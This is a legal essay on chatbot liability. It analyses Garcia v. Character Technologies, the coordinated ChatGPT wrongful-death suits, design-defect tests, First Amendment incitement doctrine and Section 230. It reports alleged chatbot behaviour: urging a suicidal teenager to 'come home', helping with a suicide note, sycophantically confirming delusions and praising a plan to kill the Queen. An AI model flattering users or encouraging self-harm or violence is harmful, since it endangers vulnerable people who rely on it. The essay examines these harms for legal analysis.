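English law is less promising for plaintiffs. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for "goods or electricity", which probably does not include an online chatbot. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, expressly covers software.

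### Books, charts and apps

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the book's information was not a product. It feared that authors would keep useful ideas to themselves if they were strictly liable for every mistake. It also rejected a negligence claim, because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

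Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products after pilots relied on faulty ones and crashed. The Ninth Circuit accepted those decisions, but it compared a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for. Some uses of ChatGPT, such as working out a schedule for reducing a patient's medication, are arguably closer to the compass, while a conversation about whether life is worth living is much closer to the book.

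Courts have applied the same reasoning to entertainment. They refused to treat ideas as products in cases about Dungeons & Dragons, a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing, and films, games and websites that allegedly influenced a school shooter. In each case, the plaintiff's underlying complaint was that a story had influenced someone's thinking.

Plaintiffs' lawyers got around these decisions by suing over an app's features. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), three young men had died in a car that reached 123 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, and many users believed that the app would reward them for going faster than 100. The Ninth Circuit let the parents sue. Section 230, which protects online services from liability for other people's content, did not apply because the claim did not depend on what anyone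 had written in a Snapchat message. The parents had claimed negligent design, and the court did not decide whether Snapchat was a product under strict liability law, although lawyers sometimes cite *Lemmon* as if it had.

In the lawsuits accusing Meta, TikTok and other companies of addicting children, judges disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In the federal cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in November 2023 to label whole platforms as products or services. She considered each alleged defect separately, asking whether it was like a fault in a physical object or was a complaint about ideas. She found that poor age checks and parental controls were like faults in an object, since many physical products have child locks.

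A month earlier, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court had reached the opposite result in the parallel state suits (*Social Media Cases*, 2023). She dismissed the product liability claims but let a negligence claim continue, and a jury found Meta negligent in March 2026. The ChatGPT cases are also in California's state courts. One trial judge's ruling does not bind another, so Judge Schulman can choose either approach, but Kuhl's decision is a useful precedent for OpenAI.

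### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia* was the first prominent case in which a judge had to apply these precedents to a chatbot. The facts come from the complaint of Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother. Judge Anne Conway had to assume the complaint was true in her May 2025 order (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025).

Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, when its app store listing still rated it suitable for 12-year-olds. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and fell in love with one of them, Daenerys Targaryen. Some of the conversations were sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without her. Over the following months he withdrew to his bedroom, left the school basketball team and did worse in class. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

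In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and promised the character that he would come home to her. He asked what she would say if he could come home right now, and the character urged him to. He killed himself moments later.

The character's last reply did not mention suicide and would have been harmless in most conversations. If it contributed to Sewell's death, it did so because Sewell, who was 14, had come to treat the fictional character as a person he could join. A claim about the app's design therefore fits the facts better than a claim about the words of that reply.

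Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Judge Conway was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

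Conway found little guidance on what counts as a product in Florida's statement of strict liability, which gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but no definition. She relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida trial court treated the Lyft app as a product because a pedestrian blamed the app itself, not any idea in it, for distracting the driver who hit him.

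She then separated Garcia's complaints about content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide, from those about design. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

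Lawyers have described this ruling differently. National Law Review reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary, says the question remained open. Conway answered it for claims about design. But she had seen no evidence, and she did not say whether each alleged defect would count as a design defect once a jury had heard how the app worked.

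In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are part of the company's own expression. He would restrict product liability to physical things.

Goldman's objection is strong against one step in Conway's reasoning. She wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Every sentence an app displays is possible only because of its design, so this argument by itself would turn any complaint about content into a complaint about a product. But Goldman goes too far in concluding that there is no line between the two. The speed filter in *Lemmon* was dangerous whatever the passengers wrote to their friends. A chatbot nearly always does its harm through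 words, so a judge has to look at each feature separately.

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. For that claim, Florida law requires outrageous conduct, which usually means offensive physical contact. The defendant must also have directed the conduct at the person suing, unless that person is a parent who was there to see it. Everything happened on Sewell's phone without his mother's knowledge. Most bereaved parents would have the same problem with this claim, whatever the product.

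No higher court reviewed the order. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as the free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. A settlement in January 2026 ended the dispute before trial. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, treats the order as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to call software a product. That reading is fair, but the order is one trial judge's view of Florida law and binds no other court.

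### Can the supplier of the model be liable?

Garcia sued Google because Shazeer and De Freitas had worked there on an earlier language model, LaMDA. According to her complaint, Google refused in 2021 to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. Its employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's text. The two engineers left that November and founded Character Technologies. In 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing. In August 2024, five months after Sewell died, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired both men.

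In Florida, a company that supplies a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the company took a substantial part in building the component into a product and this made the product defective. Conway held that Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had copied technology that Google had published. But Garcia alleged that Google originally built the underlying model, contributed intellectual property to the app's design, and supplied specialised chips without which there would have been no product. Conway thought this was enough for the claim to continue.

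Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which required that Google actually knew of the wrong and gave substantial help. She thought Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA could support an inference that it knew. She distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* because Twitter had offered the same service to everyone, while Google had allegedly tailored its help to one customer.

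Google told Reuters that it was "entirely separate" from Character.AI and did not design or manage any part of the app, according to Futurism. Goldman fears the component ruling could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for whatever a customer builds with it, which would discourage companies from letting others use their models.

The ruling is probably narrower than that. A company that sells the same access to thousands of app developers does not take a substantial part in designing each app, though it could still be liable if the model itself were defective. The inference about Google's knowledge is weaker, because Google's staff may have known in 2021 that people tend to trust chatbots too much without Google knowing in 2023 that another company's finished app was defective. Goldman adds that later safety work, which Conway could not consider at that stage, might have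 resolved the original concerns.

### The tests for a defect

Even if a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff has to show that it was defective. California allows two ways of proving a design defect, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Adam Raine's parents rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. It suits their allegations well because a jury hardly needs expert testimony to decide that parents do not expect a homework helper to advise a child on suicide.

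In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the test to products whose safety ordinary people can judge. OpenAI can argue that jurors have no sense of how a language model should behave after hundreds of pages of conversation. It can also argue that users now know chatbots make mistakes, but that argument would have the odd result of improving a maker's legal position as its product's dangers became better known.

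The risk-utility test, which California courts call risk-benefit, compares the product's design with other possible designs. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to justify the design. In many other states, the plaintiff has to identify a reasonable alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2015 and kept the consumer-expectations test.

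Judge Learned Hand's formula from a 1947 negligence case gives a rough idea of the comparison. A precaution is worth taking if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is its burden, *P* is how much it reduces the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the loss. For a chatbot, most of the burden is likely to be lost usefulness. Adding a rule to end certain conversations costs little money, but it would annoy or even harm people whose conversations it ended needlessly.

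Some lawyers doubt that this test can work for language models. National Law Review notes that developers may argue that nobody can trace a particular reply to particular code, so nobody can identify which part of the design was at fault. But a court can judge a medicine by how often it causes a side effect, even if scientists do not understand the mechanism. Similarly, engineers can run two versions of a model through thousands of test conversations and compare how often each one encourages a suicidal user to end their life. This comparison would help to show a defect, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the defect caused a particular death.

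A plaintiff can claim failure to warn without showing that the product should have been designed differently. In California, a maker is strictly liable if it did not warn of a risk that was known, or that scientists could have known about, when it distributed the product. What OpenAI knew therefore matters even under strict liability. When Judge Seeborg refused to pause the federal suit over Soelberg's death, he noted that what a company knew about the risk of suicide may differ from what it knew about the risk of violence towards others, according to Daily Journal. A warning that ChatGPT can worsen suicidal thoughts would not necessarily have alerted anyone to the danger that Soelberg posed to his mother.

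The plaintiff also has to show that a warning would have prevented the harm. Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers, and Conway accepted this as sufficient at the pleading stage. Character.AI's lawyers objected that she had not claimed to monitor his use of technology or to read the warnings that came with software. Goldman asks whether she would have seen a warning, since Sewell was the one using the app. A notice sent to parents would avoid this problem. A line of small print probably wouldn't make much difference to an adult who is already psychotic.

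### Five features, with and without the words

One can apply Conway's distinction in practice by asking whether a plaintiff could explain the defect to an engineer who had never read the conversation. The easier that would be, the more the claim resembles *Lemmon* rather than *Winter*.

**The lack of an age check** is a defect that an engineer could understand without reading any of the chatbot's messages. Goldman argues that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online, so an app without one cannot be defective. He wrote this in 2025, before the Supreme Court's June decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify ages. The decision concerned sexual material that states may keep from children, so it does not settle the matter for chatbots, but Goldman's rule now has an exception. A better defence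 is that an age check would have protected Sewell only if the app had then turned him away or talked to him differently, and how a chatbot should talk to a 14-year-old is partly a question about content. The claim is also irrelevant to most of the people suing OpenAI, since only two of the eight users in the petition to coordinate the ChatGPT cases were minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

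**Memory.** A plaintiff can describe a chatbot's memory without quoting any of its messages. Garcia (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that chatbots' memory builds a psychiatric profile of children. The obvious alternative design would store a user's dietary preferences but not his belief that his mother is spying on him. A maker can reply that people want memory, that it is harmless for nearly all of them, and that the injury came from what the model did with the facts. The last point is weak, because the purpose of memory is to shape the model's replies. A stronger reply is that memory can protect people, since a chatbot with no record of last week's conversation about suicide might treat tonight's question about medication as routine.

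McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs' theories in the suit over Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, include ChatGPT's failure to disengage in a crisis. This resembles a claim that a saw should stop when a hand touches the blade, but the software would have to recognise a crisis from the words, mainly the user's, and it would make mistakes. Suppose that 1,500 users out of a million are in danger, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people who were in danger and 9,985 who were not, so only about one alarm in eight would be right.

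How false alarms affect the risk-utility test depends on what the chatbot does after an alarm. Showing a crisis-line number to nearly 10,000 people who do not need it does little harm, and neither does refusing to discuss suicide methods with them. Cutting all of them off would do more harm, and a suicidal person might take it as another rejection. The plaintiffs therefore have a better case if they argue that ChatGPT should have changed course, or passed the conversation to a trained person, than if they argue that it should have ended the conversation.

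**A humanlike persona** is partly design and partly content. Character.AI displayed moving dots, as if the character were typing, and an engineer could remove them without changing anything the character wrote. The "uhm" and the stutter that Garcia complained of are words, but they express no idea. A character's claim to be a real person is a statement, however, and a court that followed *Winter* strictly would treat it as content. The defence will compare these characters to those in novels and video games, which are meant to seem lifelike. It can add that Character.AI displayed a notice telling users that everything its characters wrote was made up. A jury would have to decide whether a 14-year-old believed the notice or the character. Conway thought the model's humanlike nature was a clear enough defect to support the component claim against Google.

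Sycophancy is the hardest case, because it exists only in what the model writes. A plaintiff's best argument is that OpenAI trained the model by rewarding replies that users liked, and did too little to stop it learning to flatter them. On this account, the defect is a measurable tendency across many conversations on any subject, and the transcript is evidence of it. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update in April 2025 helps to show that a less sycophantic design was feasible, because the company went back to the previous version. But that update was in use for only a few days, so most plaintiffs also have to show that the ordinary version of GPT-4o was too sycophantic.

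The defence can reply that agreeing with someone expresses an opinion, and that a court would in effect be ordering the model to argue with its users. This argument has some force when the subject is politics or religion, but much less when a user says that his family is poisoning him, because a rule against confirming delusions does not favour any side in a public debate. Sycophancy also creates a problem of proof that the other features do not, because a jury would have to decide what a less agreeable model would have written to the user and whether that would have changed what he did.

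The features may matter most in combination. Memory makes a flattering model more persuasive, and a persona gives the user a reason to trust it. A plaintiff can reasonably argue that OpenAI should have tested the design as a whole. But the broader the alleged defect, the harder it is to identify an alternative design that would still be a useful chatbot.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

Judge Schulman will face most of these issues in San Francisco. The petition that created the proceeding covered eight suits, five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 and three over users who survived. All eight alleged design defects, inadequate testing and a failure to warn. The petition, which accompanies San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lists the features that allegedly made users dependent: persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, prompts to keep talking, and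 availability at any hour. By The Volokh Conspiracy's count, four of the suits also claimed negligence on the theory that OpenAI had broken a statute.

Most of that list follows the approach that worked in *Garcia*. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law brought both cases. They may also have learned from the social media litigation that a California case needs a negligence claim, in case the judge follows Kuhl and finds that there is no product.

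OpenAI supported coordination, which lets one judge decide its main legal defences for every case in the group. The order of 3 February 2026 paused all the suits and barred challenges to the complaints until a trial judge for the coordinated cases took over. It also assigned review of that judge's decisions to the First District of the California Court of Appeal. A ruling from that court would carry much more weight than Conway's order.

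OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and in *Raine* it has also blamed misuse, citing terms that forbid users to seek help with self-harm. In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. That will be difficult for OpenAI to show, because it trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users and so must have expected some. But a company can foresee a kind of misuse without being responsible for every result, and OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT caused the deaths. It is also likely to rely on the First Amendment and Section 230.

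If the claims survive, the plaintiffs will ask for OpenAI's safety evaluations, product plans, and records of pre-release attempts to make the model produce harmful responses. National Law Review predicts that the main dispute will take place at this stage. The documents could show whether OpenAI tested long conversations with suicidal users, what a safer version would have cost, and whether managers rejected one. Under the risk-utility test, that evidence would be more useful than additional transcripts of distressing conversations.

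The group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026. That day, Focal News still described whether a chatbot is a product or a service as a central question. There appears to have been no ruling on it by then, and no trial date. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published the same day, describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

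## Is a chatbot's encouragement protected speech or incitement?

A plaintiff who can show that a chatbot was defective may still lose if the claim depends on what the chatbot wrote. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), it has also limited private lawsuits, because a court that makes someone pay damages for speaking is using the power of the state. Of the exceptions to this protection, incitement seems closest to these cases. Incitement is speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action.

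### The incitement test

The test for incitement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader of advocating violence as a means of political reform after he said at a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speaker is trying to bring about "imminent lawless action" and the words are likely to produce it.

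A speaker therefore loses protection only if he intends his words to bring about an action, the action is illegal and imminent, and the words are likely to produce it. The Supreme Court has since indicated, in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), that intent here means purpose or knowledge, not mere recklessness.

*Hess v. Indiana* (1973) shows how strictly the U.S. Supreme Court applies the imminence requirement. Sheriff's deputies were clearing anti-war demonstrators from a street at Indiana University when Gregory Hess said loudly that they would take the street "later", or perhaps "again". The Court held that this was at worst advocacy of illegal action "at some indefinite future time". It also relied on two witnesses who said Hess had not been speaking to anyone in particular. Justice Rehnquist dissented because he thought a loud remark to a crowd during a confrontation could easily be a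 call to carry on.

In 1927, Justice Louis Brandeis gave the usual reason for requiring imminence when he argued that if people have time to discuss a bad idea, the remedy is more speech. That reasoning is weaker for a private conversation with a chatbot, because nobody else hears it and can respond.

### Three invented replies

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about political assassinations, and it replies that tyrants deserve to die and that history honours their killers. The reply names no victim, place or time. A columnist could publish the same words, and the First Amendment would protect her even if a reader later shot a politician.

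Suppose a man writes from his car outside his former manager's house. He says he has a weapon and is losing his nerve, and the chatbot tells him to go in tonight before he changes his mind. If a human who wanted the attack to happen had sent that message, it would meet every part of the test. The attack is a serious crime and only minutes away, and a wavering man who has come that far may well give in to pressure. If the man were a novelist asking for a line of dialogue, the same words would be neither intended nor likely to cause an attack.

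A chatbot message urging someone to commit a crime next month would probably not be incitement, because the crime would not be imminent. A human who sent the same message could still be guilty of solicitation. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court treated speech intended to bring about a particular crime as unprotected, without requiring the crime to be imminent. The speaker's intent therefore matters more than the timing when someone privately urges another person to commit a specific crime.

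In the last example, a student tells the chatbot that he hates his classmates and later asks when the library is busiest. The chatbot tells him. Its answer advocates nothing, so *Brandenburg* hardly applies. A human who gave the same answer would be guilty of assisting an attack only if he meant to help.

The reported cases are harder to classify. Sewell Setzer died moments after a Character.AI character urged him to come home, but the message did not mention suicide. Jaswant Singh Chail's chatbot called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise" at some point in the three weeks before he acted. Unlike Hess, Chail had a definite plan, but an American court might still not consider an attack weeks away to be imminent.

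### Where the test does not fit

In all three invented examples, the answer depends on what a human speaker intended. When a chatbot writes the message, there is no human speaker whose intent a court can examine. If the court still requires intent, the maker keeps its protection even for the message urging the man to go in tonight, although a stranger who typed the same words could lose that protection. The intent requirement exists so that people can argue passionately for unpopular causes without risking prison. It would be odd for that requirement to protect a machine's encouragement more than a human's.

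The incitement exception's requirement of "lawless action" raises a separate problem when a chatbot encourages suicide, which is generally not a crime. Read literally, the exception covers a chatbot that urges a boy to shoplift but not one that urges him to kill himself. Minnesota's Supreme Court adopted the literal reading in *Melchert-Dinkel* and refused to treat encouraging suicide as incitement. In *Carter*, the Massachusetts court relied instead on the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct.

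A California appeal court has applied the incitement test to suicide without explaining why suicide should count as lawless. California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, so the encourager at least breaks the law there. This approach is more sensible than Minnesota's, but the defendants benefited from it.

### Songs, films and games

In that California case, John McCollum, a 19-year-old with a drinking problem and serious emotional difficulties, killed himself in October 1984 while listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. His family sued Osbourne and CBS Records. They relied on the song "Suicide Solution", which contained a 28-second instrumental break with barely intelligible lyrics, sung at one and a half times the normal speed of speech. They also alleged that Osbourne had a special relationship with troubled young fans, whom he addressed in his songs as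 "you".

Justice Croskey (1988), in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc*, assumed that all this was true and still upheld the dismissal of the suit. The family had to show that Osbourne intended his music to bring about a listener's imminent suicide and that it was likely to, and Croskey found neither. The lyrics did not order anyone to act at a particular time, and reasonable people do not take song lyrics as literal commands. John had not been listening to that song when he died. Croskey added that the idea of suicide as an acceptable escape from an unendurable life has a long intellectual tradition, and that Osbourne was free to advocate it. He also reasoned that musicians would censor themselves if they had to pay damages for such songs.

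Some of this reasoning does not apply to chatbots, because a chatbot writes plain prose to one person, often in answer to a question about what that person should do, and users reasonably take its advice literally. Croskey's concern about self-censorship applies better. If a developer risked damages whenever a conversation about death preceded a suicide, it might forbid its model to discuss death at all, even with the bereaved.

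*McCollum* also weakens the argument that knowledge can satisfy the intent requirement. A family could argue that OpenAI knows its model will encourage a few of its hundreds of millions of users to die, and that knowledge is a form of intent under *Counterman*. But the McCollums alleged that the defendants knew the music would produce an uncontrollable impulse in people like John, and Croskey still required that the defendants had specifically intended the suicide.

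Other courts reached similar results. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co* (1981), heard by the California Court of Appeal, a girl sued over an attack by people who had copied a scene from a television film. Her lawyer admitted that he could prove negligence and recklessness but not incitement, and she lost. The Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992) reported that the Supreme Court let stand rulings for Osbourne that year in two more suits, over the suicides of teenagers in Georgia.

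In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls shot dead by a 14-year-old at a Kentucky school sued companies behind video games, a film and websites that he had used. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected the claims mainly because the companies could not have foreseen the murders. On free speech, it noted that the parents blamed a gradual weakening of the boy's aversion to violence, which is very far from the imminence required for incitement. Families who blame months of sycophantic conversation with a chatbot face the same objection, unless they can point to a particular message shortly before the death.

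The court also thought that legislators, who can write a clear rule in advance, should decide how to protect children from harmful speech, rather than juries after the event. Eugene Volokh, the First Amendment scholar, quoted that passage in a brief defending Netflix, which he reprinted in Reason. A family had sued Netflix, blaming *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a girl's suicide, for the death of a 15-year-old. Volokh argued that the Constitution also prevents courts from penalising a drama's makers for leaving out a warning, since the government generally cannot compel people to speak. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Netflix without deciding these questions, because the parents had sued too late and the siblings had no right to sue for wrongful death.

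The argument about warnings is weaker in the ChatGPT cases, most of which include a claim for failure to warn. A warning that long conversations can worsen delusions is a factual statement about how a product behaves, and courts give the government more freedom to require such statements than to require a disclaimer on a story.

### Cases that went the other way

*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) is the most helpful precedent for plaintiffs in California. A Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the area and announcing his destinations on air. Two teenagers chasing him forced another motorist into the central barrier, and the motorist died when his car overturned. California's Supreme Court held the station liable for negligence. It rejected the free-speech defence in a few lines, writing that the First Amendment does not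 excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

The station had plainly not intended anyone to die, so *Weirum* is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires intent. In *McCollum*, Croskey suggested that the station's reckless urging was a kind of incitement. He distinguished Osbourne's records because the musicians had made them years earlier, with no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of" particular listeners, whereas the station had urged people on in real time. A chatbot conversation involves both dynamic interaction and live importuning. It is more interactive than the broadcasts in *Weirum*, because the disc jockey could not hear how each listener was responding.

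*Weirum* binds Judge Schulman, who is overseeing the coordinated ChatGPT cases, and the appeal court above him. But Volokh believes that later California decisions have severely limited it, and that the First Amendment required those limits. OpenAI can also point out that a human at the radio station chose to broadcast each announcement, while nobody at OpenAI chose ChatGPT's individual replies.

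In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three people murdered in Maryland sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers that the murderer, James Perry, had used. Paladin was confident of its constitutional defence. Solely to get a quick ruling on it, the company accepted that it had intended the book to help criminals, along with other facts that would otherwise have made it liable for aiding and abetting the murders. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit, because detailed help with committing murder is not abstract advocacy. Paladin settled before trial.

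*Rice* shows that a plaintiff does not always need to prove incitement. The court allowed a claim for assisting a crime even though Perry could have bought the book months before he used it. But Paladin had conceded intent, and plaintiffs in the chatbot cases cannot expect OpenAI to do the same. The decision would be more useful against someone who deliberately built a chatbot to coach killers.

The plaintiffs who lost the songs and games cases mostly complained that an idea published to the general public had gradually influenced one unusual member of the audience. In *Weirum*, the station told particular people to do something dangerous immediately, and in *Rice*, the publisher gave practical help that it admitted was meant for criminals. Chatbots can produce all these kinds of speech, sometimes in one conversation, so a court would do better to look at the particular messages than to decide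 whether chatbots in general are more like records or radio stations.

### The speech ruling in *Garcia*

All these cases concerned words that humans had written or spoken. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company's lawyer cited the suits over Osbourne's song and Dungeons & Dragons and argued that the "medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News. Judge Anne Conway was not convinced. In her May 2025 order, an exhibit to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she decided one free-speech question in the company's favour but left the more important one open.

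Character Technologies had relied on its users' right to receive speech. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, points out that this argument allows a court to avoid deciding whether the speaker is the chatbot or its creators. A party to a lawsuit normally cannot rely on someone else's rights, but courts often let sellers defend their customers' rights. Conway cited the cases of a beer vendor who challenged an Oklahoma law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women, and a lecturer who defied a ban on giving contraceptives to unmarried people. She held that the company could likewise assert its users' rights.

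The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters with those in video games, which the Supreme Court had protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Conway wanted to know how they were similar, not just whether they were. In *Brown*, the Court had explained that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. Conway thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model communicate ideas in that sense.

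Conway drew instead on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts with a particular message carries out a human choice about what to say. She wondered whether any human has made that choice when the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model decides what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case, and concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

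Conway postponed deciding whether language models are speech, and the company could have raised the question again after discovery. Courthouse News reported that she had said they are not, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* more accurately called the ruling a "punt".

### Can there be speech without a speaker?

Free-speech lawyers criticised even this cautious ruling. FIRE (2025) supported the company's request for an immediate appeal and argued that a chatbot's output expresses the choices of its developers and users. Developers select the training material and reward some kinds of reply over others, much as the organisers of a parade decide who may march. Users shape the output through their prompts. In AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), Calvert objects that Barrett was writing about editorial decisions over other people's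 posts, whereas *Garcia* concerned newly written words and the right to receive them. He adds that interactivity is not new, since choose-your-own-adventure books let readers decide the plot.

Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, rejects the idea that output is less expressive because the system gives users what they want. Film studios do the same for audiences, and nobody doubts that their films are speech. She notes that Conway herself referred to "expressions within the app" in the part of the order on product liability. But Bambauer agrees with that part of the order, so she does not think free speech defeats every claim. Goldman thinks strings of words are obviously speech and that the sensible question is who the speaker is. But he is uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive words when the boy who received them was allegedly addicted to them and used them to harm himself.

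Garcia's lawyers answered that speech requires a speaker who intends to express something, and that language models have no intentions in the human sense, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*. They cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, in which a court remarked that a talking cat was not a person with constitutional rights. The company replied that the remark was a humorous footnote, and that nobody in *Miles* had claimed a right to listen to the cat.

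A law clinic at the University of Colorado supported Garcia on behalf of three youth organisations. Grigic summarises the clinic's argument in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, writing that a model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. The clinic also compared free speech with copyright, which does not cover work that no human created. The comparison is unconvincing, because copyright exists to reward authors, while the First Amendment also protects readers. Florida could not ban Shakespeare's plays, for example, even though they have no copyright.

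The best argument for protection is that the government might otherwise ban chatbots that criticise it, as EFF, a digital-rights group, warns. The law can prevent that without treating a chatbot as having opinions. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without asking whether the foreign governments that sent it had any constitutional rights. Users may likewise have a right to receive a model's words even if nobody meant to say them.

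FIRE's claim that the output is the developer's own expression is harder to accept for the messages in these lawsuits. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT helped their son with a suicide note. OpenAI chooses its model's general tone and many of its refusals, but it does not claim that it wanted ChatGPT to give that help. If such a message expressed the company's views, the plaintiffs would have much better evidence of intent. The plaintiffs have a similar difficulty, because Garcia's complaint, which FIRE quotes, describes the chatbot's messages as the defendants' own words, while her lawyers were telling the court that the messages had no speaker.

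Even if courts accept that a chatbot's output is speech, they must decide how much protection it gets. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, thinks that protection would probably defeat most claims, including those for negligence, unless plaintiffs could meet the incitement test. This may go too far, because the First Amendment does not always require intent. FIRE argues that output must be speech because people have sued AI companies for defamation, and only speech can defame, but a private person can often win a defamation suit by proving negligence. Doctors and lawyers also pay damages for careless advice to their clients. The cases Calvert and FIRE rely on mostly involved defendants who had published something to the general public. Courts have not settled whether the same rule should apply to advice that software writes for one person.

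English courts would apply Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights rather than *Brandenburg*. Article 10 protects free expression but allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect health or the rights of others. That is one reason Parliament could make it a crime to encourage suicide even when nobody attempts it.

### Rulings since *Garcia*

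No later court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. The *Garcia* settlement ended the best chance of an early appellate ruling. National Law Review expects the coordinated ChatGPT cases to take up the question, but Judge Schulman began planning that litigation only in July 2026, according to Swift.

The closest later decision concerns social media. California passed a law to protect children from addictive feeds, which automatically select posts for each user. TikTok, Meta, Google and YouTube asked a federal court to block its enforcement against them, arguing that the law burdened their speech and their users' speech. Davila (2026) denied the request in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported California, describes this as a ruling that addictive features are not protected speech.

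The decision helps plaintiffs who complain about a chatbot's prompts to keep talking, because those prompts resemble an addictive feed. It helps much less with a message that encourages suicide, because that claim depends on what the words mean. A judge can regulate how a feed arranges other people's posts without objecting to any of them. Davila's order is also not a final judgment, since he was deciding only whether to block the law while the case continued.

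### Section 230

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, could end a case without any ruling on the First Amendment. It bars courts from treating a provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit read the protection broadly enough to cover a company that knew about the harmful posts. FIRE's brief says that hundreds of courts have followed that reading. The Supreme Court could have reconsidered it in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case on other grounds.

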